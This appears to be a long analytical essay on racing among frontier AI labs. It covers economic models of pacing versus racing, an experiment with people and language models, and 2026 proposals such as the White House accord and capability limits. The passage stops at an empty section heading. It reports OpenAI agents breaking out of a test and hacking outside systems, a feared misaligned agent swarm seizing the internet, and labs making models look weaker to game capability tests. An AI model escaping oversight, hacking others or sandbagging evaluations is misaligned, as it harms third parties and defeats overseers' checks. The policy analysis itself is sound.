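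A firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of capability it adds, and shrink at a smaller rate β for each unit its rival adds. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace, advancing along the threshold at speed *g*, profits grow at only *g*(α − β).

Suppose the two firms are level, exactly at the threshold. A stream of profits that starts at 1 a year, grows at rate *k* and loses value at a discount rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* − *k*). Pacing is therefore worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). Racing brings faster growth, but the hazard acts like an extra discount, because a future profit counts only if no disaster comes first. Racing is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ), where λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as valuable as the actual, possibly rising one does. Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger:

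*r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, profits grow at 4 per cent a year under racing and 2 per cent under pacing, so the firms prefer to pace once the effective hazard reaches 2 per cent a year. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, pacing is worth 33 times current annual profits. Racing is worth 50 times annual profits if the hazard is 1 per cent, but only 25 times if it is 3 per cent.

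Below that cutoff, both firms are better off racing, so their interests don't conflict. Either can also secure the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so no promise to pace forever would hold. More trust wouldn't help. A hazard just under 2 per cent a year adds up to a risk of about 18 per cent over a decade. Two firms that agreed completely would accept that risk, because Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits and not the harm to anyone else. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of that harm into account.

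### When both outcomes are stable

Firms that prefer joint pacing may still race, because racing can remain an equilibrium when the hazard is well above 2 per cent a year. Suppose a firm has a small lead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. It still suffers the losses caused by the rival's progress, which it would avoid if both slowed, so β drops out of the formula. Slowing alone is worthwhile only when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, that threshold is 5 per cent a year.

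| Effective hazard per year | Equilibrium plans |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing only |
| 2% to 5% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 5% | Pacing only |

In the middle region, each firm's best plan depends on what it expects from the other. This is the assurance game that the labs' public commitments imply. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, of a firm on the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival. If it expects the rival to catch up and then pace, it waits, and the two stay safe from then on. If it expects the rival to race forever, waiting is worth 0.3396 per unit of its current profits and racing 0.3448, so it races, though the difference is only 1.5 per cent of the firm's value.

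The opportunity to pause can also expire. A pause doesn't remove the danger from existing systems, so firms far above the threshold would still face it for a long time while safety caught up. If they are too far above the threshold, they would rather keep racing. A lab that plans to race now and slow down later could therefore find that it no longer benefits from slowing down.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because the firms give up less growth. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs, to 1 and 2.5 per cent. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium if the firms expect each other to race, even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

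Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a new system earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a lag. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 3 per cent, the firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to almost 12 years. If the hazard is 2.1 per cent, barely above the lower cutoff, the limit is about 13 months. The effect of secrecy thus depends heavily on how much the firms gain from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the lag.

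Their conclusion about transparency seems to contradict that of Armstrong and colleagues, but competitors use information differently in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team makes one irrevocable choice and uses what it knows about a rival to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In theirs, a firm can respond later, so it can use the same knowledge to punish racing, which gives the rival a reason not to start. Labs are in both situations, because they can change course every month but cannot undo the release of a model's weights.

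The 4 per cent growth figure is low for an industry like AI. If racing made profits grow at 70 per cent a year, the lower cutoff would be a hazard of 35 per cent a year. The model would also work only if the firms discounted the future at more than 70 per cent, since otherwise endless growth would have infinite value. The model is more useful for showing how hazard, growth and secrecy interact than for identifying which region today's labs are in.

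### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger favours restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues instead that the prospect of a worse disaster does nothing to delay deployment. The players in its model decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, and each expects the other to deploy if it waits. A disaster would harm the leader and the follower alike, so a player expects the same harm whether it deploys or waits, and the harm cancels out when it compares the two. Making the disaster worse even widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", where both sides rush although the expected value of deploying is negative.

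The two results differ because a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model reduces the hazard by waiting, which holds back the frontier, whereas a player that waits in the preemption model only lets its rival take the same gamble. The Americans feared Germany would do this in Bostrom's bomb example. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

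The dispute is mostly over whether rivals can still influence one another. The preemption paper also argues that smaller disasters won't work as warnings, because the prize for winning stays the same. OpenAI's brief pause after its agents broke out of a test is weak evidence against this.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

A lab might hurry because it wants to beat its rivals or because it ignores most of the harm its speed could do to others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate these reasons in a scenario with three labs. The scenario covers the takeoff period, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make AI more capable.

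Slower research leaves more time to learn about safety, but it also means that a lab spends more months with dangerous systems in use. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 per cent, and in Gan's main scenario delay lowers the risk overall. Racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the labs' combined payoff would limit that research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, lengthening the takeoff to 69 months and reducing the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. That share is enough because computing power doubles every six months and so grows about 2,900-fold over the 69 months.

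The gap between 18 and 69 months comes from what each lab counts when it considers another month of delay. Under the common rule, the only loss from a month's delay is the 0.25 per cent by which the labs discount later rewards, so delay is worthwhile as long as it removes at least that much hazard. A racing lab also risks losing the prize, the extra value that goes to the commercial leader. Each month of delay lowers its chance of winning, which by Gan's figures is equivalent to losing another 2.5 per cent, for a total of 2.75 per cent. A catastrophe would destroy all three labs' stakes, but each lab counts only its own, so it gives the hazard a third of the proper weight. It therefore delays another month only if doing so removes at least three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent.

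| What the labs take into account | Hazard a month of delay must remove | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race: contest for the prize, a third of the hazard | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest for the prize, all of the hazard they add | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, a third of the hazard | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule: no contest, all of the hazard | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

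The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which motive one removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs first count the full hazard, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two motives multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard behaves as if every advantage of speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

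Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 per cent of the gap. Gan also ran the scenario with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest then explains 69 per cent of the gap if it comes first and 20 per cent if it comes second, an average of 44. Averaging is a reasonable way to divide the gap between the two motives, but it can't show what a real policy would achieve, because a policy has to address one motive first.

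### One lab, a shared frontier and the limits of the scenario

If one of Gan's three labs adopts the share that the common rule would set, its rivals slow down only a little, from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Gan calls this much less than a common rule would achieve, but 18 percentage points is a very large effect for one lab, large enough to fail Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test. However, on Gan's formula, that lab would finish about four years behind the others, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 per cent.

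In Gan's model, if every lab open-sourced its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance a shared frontier, so its effects on the hazard and on everyone's arrival date would shrink in the same proportion, and the lab would weigh the two effects fully against each other. In practice, though, labs publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish reaches foreign rivals. Gan's hazard also covers only the labs' loss of control over their own systems. Publishing everything would give the same abilities to anyone who wanted to build a weapon, so it could worsen a Type-1 vulnerability even if it slowed the race.

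More safety work helps less than one might hope. When Gan raised the share of computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs raced faster, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54 per cent. Gan applies this result to the safety audits in a September 2026 White House accord, which sets no limit on speed.

The scenario doesn't predict how fast labs will go. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The fitted contest is moderate, since a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. But the method attributes to the contest any racing that discounting and neglected hazard don't explain, so the fitted strength would include any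 effect of national pride or an executive's ambition.

If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest can produce the assumed behaviour. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates below that threshold, at 5 to 10 per cent, although those researchers weren't asked about a full-speed takeoff. Gan also holds each lab's research share constant throughout, fixes its safety effort, leaves out revenue from customers and assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. A lab that could limit its slowdown to the last few months, when most of the hazard arises, might do much better than these figures suggest.

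### More rivals

With two labs instead of three, the takeoff in Gan's model lasts nearly 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With four or five, it lasts under 15 months and the chance is 81 per cent. The number of labs doesn't change the total hazard at a given speed in this model, so the increase comes from the labs' incentives. When there are more labs, each has more competitors to take the prize from and considers a smaller part of the hazard.

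In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They show that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, which raises the risk that the first artificial general intelligence brings doom. They also identify a critical number of firms above which firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value. When there are fewer firms than this, each expects to gain from reaching it. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can make the outcome safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

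Mergers, binding commitments or a cautious public project could therefore reduce the risk in some circumstances. Merged labs would also hold more power, a drawback that a model of speed and safety does not include.

Competition doesn't always reduce safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines ordinary failures, such as a travel company's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. Companies that deploy a chatbot pay for its mistakes, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The developer of the underlying model may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. The number of rivals matters less than whether the firm that takes a risk also bears the resulting losses.

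### A race between people

The formal models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed data from 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, choosing Safe moved the company one step, while choosing Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

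The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth 2 pounds, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Suppose players could only be Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout. Over the expected nine rounds, with a maximum risk of *p*, a player would earn on average:

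| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Player always Unsafe | 121.6(1 − *p*) | 68(1 − *p*) |

If both players are Safe, neither gains by switching to Unsafe once 59 is at least 121.6(1 − *p*), which requires a maximum risk *p* of at least about 0.515. If both are Unsafe, neither gains by switching to Safe until 68(1 − *p*) falls below 5.4, at a *p* of about 0.921. Between those cutoffs, both outcomes are stable, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

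Two Safe players earn more than two Unsafe ones once the risk passes about 0.13, and from there up to 0.515 the players are in a strict prisoner's dilemma. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, avoid this dilemma when they can see each other's progress immediately, because if one firm speeds up, its rival immediately stops holding back. A long enough period of secrecy brings the dilemma back.

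### What falling behind did

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time from the second round on, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted, before collecting data, that people would choose it less often at 90 per cent. A separate test of how much risk each person liked to take didn't predict their choices. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

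The two-strategy table puts risks of 60 and 90 per cent in the same region, where either outcome is stable, but this is not enough to explain the missing difference, because people can also copy their opponent. When copying is allowed, always playing Safe is never an equilibrium, and at 90 per cent the only equilibrium is to start Safe and then copy. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the researchers' evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread. At its reference setting, the reconstructed model predicts about 98 per cent Unsafe play at a risk of 60 per cent and 2 per cent at 90. People were far less sensitive to the level of risk, and the model matches their behaviour only when a great deal of randomness is added.

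Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data and found that players responded mainly to their opponent. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

The evidence that falling behind causes unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out the player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again were lower the further behind they were. Unsafe choices also put players ahead, so position is partly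 a result of the behaviour it is meant to explain. A better test would randomly assign some players a handicap.

The experiment also left out the danger that the labs' race poses to everyone else. A setback hurt only the winner, so no player's recklessness could destroy the earnings of an opponent or a bystander. The results offer some evidence about how people imitate a reckless rival, but they can't show how people would behave under a shared hazard.

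### The same game with language models

Pham and colleagues, who include both experimenters, gave the game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17 per cent of the time (GPT-5-nano) and 83 per cent of the time (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite), compared with 56 per cent for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time.

Players with similar averages could still behave differently. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while the gap between the two players best predicted what GPT-5-nano did. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last than when it led, but this reversed when its instructions described a risk-taking executive. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on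 the model. Adding players had no consistent effect.

It isn't clear that all the models understood the game. The researchers audited one smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They didn't run this audit on the other models. The study is a useful warning against simulating the lab race with chatbots, since one sentence of description can affect their choices more than the incentives do. It provides little evidence about how a lab's executives would act.

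### Technology and structure in the same formula

The models allow a more exact comparison of Bostrom's account with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's, because each number in a model mainly describes either what the technology does or the situation the competitors are in.

| Parameter | Mainly | What complicates the label |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard above the safety threshold | Technology | Safety effort changes it, and firms can respond only to the hazard they believe in |
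| Speed of safety progress | Technology | It depends on funding and computing power |
| Speed of takeoff | Technology | Investors decide how many chips to buy |
| Importance of skill compared with risk-taking | Technology | Experienced staff can move between teams |
| Value of the prize and of a lead | Structure | A lead is worth more if AI speeds up AI research |
| Enmity | Structure | Fear of what a rival could do with the technology increases it |
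| Number of rivals | Structure | Expensive training keeps small firms out |
| Visibility of rivals' progress | Structure | Someone has to be able to measure capabilities |
| Share of the harm that a firm counts | Structure | Nobody can collect damages after an extinction |
| Discount rate | Structure | Expecting a disaster makes people less patient |

Dividing Fudenberg and Koh's condition for joint pacing by 1 − *g* gives λ/(1 − *g*) ≥ α − β, with the hazard and the speed of safety progress on the left and the commercial rewards on the right. Suppose the hazard is a constant 1.5 per cent a year, *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04. The left side is then 0.03, so the firms race. They would prefer to pace if safety research sped up until *g* reached 0.625, or if a tax or a change in the market reduced α − β to 0.03.

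Bostrom holds the world order fixed and varies the technology, which amounts to changing the left side, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe look for better incentives, which amounts to changing the right side. Whether the firms race depends on both sides, so an analyst who studies only one could easily miss the remedy that takes less effort.

The inequality also complicates the idea of a black ball. In Bostrom's Type-1 cases, a more destructive technology is always worse for a world that can't police it. In a race with a shared hazard, a more dangerous technology may be safer if the firms recognize the danger and can still respond to each other. A moderate hazard could be worse if they underestimate it, because they would keep racing.

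The value of the prize is the hardest number to attribute to either technology or structure, because it depends on both. A lead is worth more if AI can speed up AI research, and less if customers switch easily or a law makes the winner share its profits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes such sharing, together with liability for the firm that deploys first. Visibility also depends on both. A regulator can order labs to disclose what their unreleased models can do, but the order achieves little if no test measures those capabilities reliably.

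The table omits what the firms expect of each other. In the region where both outcomes are stable, two industries could have the same hazard, prize and number of rivals, yet one would race while the other paced. One lab's decision to wait would accomplish almost nothing in the racing industry, but in the pacing industry it would let the lab's rival catch up and both of them stay safe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test would therefore give opposite answers in the two industries, even though their technology and incentives are identical.

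## Attempts in 2026 to slow the frontier labs

Labs that would all prefer to slow down may keep racing because each expects the others to race. Between July and December 2026, lab employees and executives, state legislators and the White House proposed ways to make development slower or safer. These efforts can be tested against Zwetsloot and Dafoe's four conditions for norms between rivals: a shared definition of the problem, agreed lines not to cross, monitoring and punishment. By early December the labs had begun to build the monitoring, but they had not agreed on a limit to the speed of development, and nobody had set a penalty for exceeding one.

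### The employees' statement

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. They argued that no company or country could slow down alone, which is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's diagnosis.

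OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes the company's view that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. The statement is not binding, but it could still help in an assurance game, since each lab learned that many people inside the others wanted a way to slow down. However, endorsing it doesn't delay any model, so a lab that intended to keep racing could have endorsed it just as easily.

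On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on all frontier labs to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. The letter had no legal force either, and antitrust law may forbid competitors to agree on how fast to improve their products.

### Amodei's plan

About a week later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Second, the OpenAI agents that attacked outside companies had shown how a large group of misaligned systems could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions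 of dollars of damage.

Under Amodei's plan, every frontier company would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to admitting the evaluators. In October, it gave that access to six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. If Anthropic broke a promise, the evaluators could embarrass it but could not fine it or stop a training run.

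OpenAI's chief executive quickly promised to match the commitment, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. This counts a little against the assumption that one lab's conduct changes nothing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained how he thinks such imitation works. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, though Amodei is not a neutral source. It should work best for measures that attract staff without slowing a company much, such as admitting evaluators. Getting companies to give up several months of capability research this way would be much harder.

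### A lawsuit against slowing down

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want an injunction and treble damages (three times their proven losses).

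The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as proof of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

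The suit may fail, because executives who say publicly that slowing down would be wise have not necessarily agreed to do it. But while it is pending, a lab that slows down with its rivals risks paying treble damages, and a lab that slows down alone still falls behind. The lawsuit thus threatens labs with a definite penalty for slowing down together, whereas neither the employees' statement nor Amodei's plan threatened any penalty for racing.

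How much the labs can work together on safety depends partly on how courts would classify their agreements. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, as illegal per se, and judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance promising to apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety research. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

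These routes suit shared testing and common standards better than a coordinated pause, which is meant to delay products. Another article in Lawfare treats the pause as the most acute form of the antitrust problem. It quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A player in an assurance game would make the same offer, but a rival that accepted Anthropic's might be joining an illegal agreement.

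Legislation would largely avoid the difficulty, because obeying the same law does not amount to an agreement between companies. The plaintiffs themselves stress that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency forced the companies to act as they did.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

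1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

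The oversight could still be useful. Basu mentions a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Independent directors might have acted on those warnings if they had received them.

Gan argues that the accord does not change why labs race. Audits don't alter the contest for the prize or the part of the danger that each lab ignores, so each lab still gains as much from going faster. Audits may lead labs to do more safety work, but some of the added safety makes speed more attractive. In his scenario, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept to the same speed. But racing labs would raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance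 would fall only to 66 per cent. Across all the improvements he tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

Racing labs that each spend a quarter of their computing power on safety still face a 54 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to about 4 per cent if a common rule also limits their capability research.

Gan's argument about incentives seems right, but his model leaves out one way audits might slow a lab. The accord says companies should fix the problems that auditors find, and fixing a serious problem could delay a model by weeks or months. How often this happens will depend on how demanding the auditors are, which his model does not measure.

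Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, partly because he assumes that each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see a rival speed up and respond, and mutual restraint can then be stable without an outside enforcer. If their model is more accurate, the accord's auditors could have supported a pledge on speed by making each lab's progress visible to the others. But the accord contains no such pledge, and the companies do not have to publish the audit results.

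### Limits on capability

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal does not currently bind any lab, including OpenAI.

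Pachocki suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5. Formally, perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next.

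Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so it can make the model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A lab at its perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

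Gaming is a particular problem because a lab near the limit wants its model to look less capable, and it is usually easier to make a model perform badly on a test than to make it perform well. California's figures on how often humans take over from self-driving cars have a similar weakness. A set of different tests, run by evaluators who can see the training process, would be harder to game than a single number.

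On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei outlined a law that would bind every frontier developer. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people) and control the pace of frontier development. Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may respond coldly. Time is short if Amodei's September forecast is right, because the dangerous swarm could then be possible between March and September 2027.

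### The four conditions

| | Shared definition of the problem | Agreed lines | Monitoring | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | The race, among the signers | None | A request for tools | None |
| Amodei's September plan | The race and recursive self-improvement | Left to negotiation | Embedded evaluators | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | Unsafe models, but not speed | None on speed | Auditors and directors | None |
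| OpenAI's capability limits | AI that outgrows its safeguards | Proposed | Perplexity, which Anthropic disputes | None so far |

People who favour pacing define it in different ways. The AI Futures Project defines it as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability appears in a country or in the world. Amodei defines it as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. The definitions would conflict if a lab finished its safety work unusually early, because the lab could go ahead under Amodei's definition but might have to wait until a set date under the AI Futures Project's.

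*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme in which evaluations would trigger pauses, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Such agreement in principle has always been easier to reach than a decision on what counts as "sufficiently dangerous", which has to be made before a particular lab has a valuable model that qualifies. AI negotiators have no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's list of restricted chemicals, as the dispute over perplexity shows.

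Monitoring has advanced further, but mostly for purposes other than slowing the labs. Evaluators inside a lab can look for dangerous behaviour and broken promises. To enforce a rule on speed, they would also need to know how the lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, finds that labs do not yet keep the records needed to check this. Some work also fits both research categories, since a better way to make models follow instructions may count as safety research and still give the lab a more capable product.

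Punishment is the condition furthest from being met. If one lab cheats, a rival can respond by speeding up, but that restarts the race. Only governments can impose fines or order a company to stop, and the US government has so far told the labs to regulate themselves.

### What delay can buy

Bostrom would ask whether each proposal changes the order in which technologies arrive. His principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that could destroy civilization, and speed up the ones that protect against them. A delay can help even if people will eventually build everything that can be built, because it can let the protection arrive first, or at least shorten the gap.

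A one-month delay can matter if it shortens the gap between a dangerous capability and a reliable defence. Suppose the capability will arrive three months before the defence, and each month of the gap carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. Delaying the capability by one month cuts the total risk from 5.9 to 4.0 per cent, a reduction of nearly a third. In Gan's scenario, if all three labs slowed just enough to lengthen the takeoff by a month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 per cent. If they could delay for at most a year, the best common rule would lower it to 47 per cent.

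Those gains depend on safety research continuing during the delay. If researchers learn nothing in that time, the gap stays the same length. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have been largely wasted because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers have an almost endless amount to learn from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

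The accord meets only half of Bostrom's standard, because it encourages protective work without slowing capability. OpenAI's limits come closer, because a lab would have to finish its safeguards before taking the next step. Amodei's September plan has the right aim, but the part that would slow development still depends on other companies and governments. Bostrom also doubts that appeals to caution work when the underlying problem is coordination, and the year's events mostly support him. Executives at competing labs publicly agreed that development might be going too fast, but by early December none of the proposals had produced a binding limit.

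### Speed, capability and chips

The structural perspective focuses on the prize, how well rivals can see each other, and rules that bind them all. Embedded evaluators do improve visibility, but the prize was unchanged. The day after the companies signed the accord, Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above 2 trillion dollars while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least 30 billion dollars in private funding. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety. That may spare it some pressure from shareholders, although private investors also expect a return.

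Bostrom's account draws attention to capability thresholds and control of inputs. For AI, the obvious input is chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Gan's formulas show why the supply of chips matters. If all the labs halved the share of computing power they spend on capability research, from 50 to 25 per cent, the takeoff would last about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is short because the stock of chips keeps growing and because doubling a lab's research computing does not double its speed. To lengthen the takeoff by a year, the labs would have to cut the share to about 8 per cent. If the stock of chips instead stopped growing when the takeoff began, the takeoff would last about 32 months, even with half of all computing power still going to capability research.

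A freeze on chips would also hold back safety research that needs computing power, an effect Gan's model leaves out. Nvidia signed the accord, but the four layers of control concern AI models, not chip sales.

Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement is the clearest example of a measure that fits both accounts. In Bostrom's terms, it holds back a capability that could advance faster than any safeguard. It would also reduce the reward for winning the race, because a short lead would stay short and a lab would lose less by waiting. The AI Futures Project's proposal also combines the accounts, through a "safety case" regime in which outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company creates and the government would cap it. The cap would both limit the danger and bind every company to the same rule. The project guesses that such a regime would cut the chance of catastrophe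 from 75 to about 40 per cent.

### Protection for the leaders

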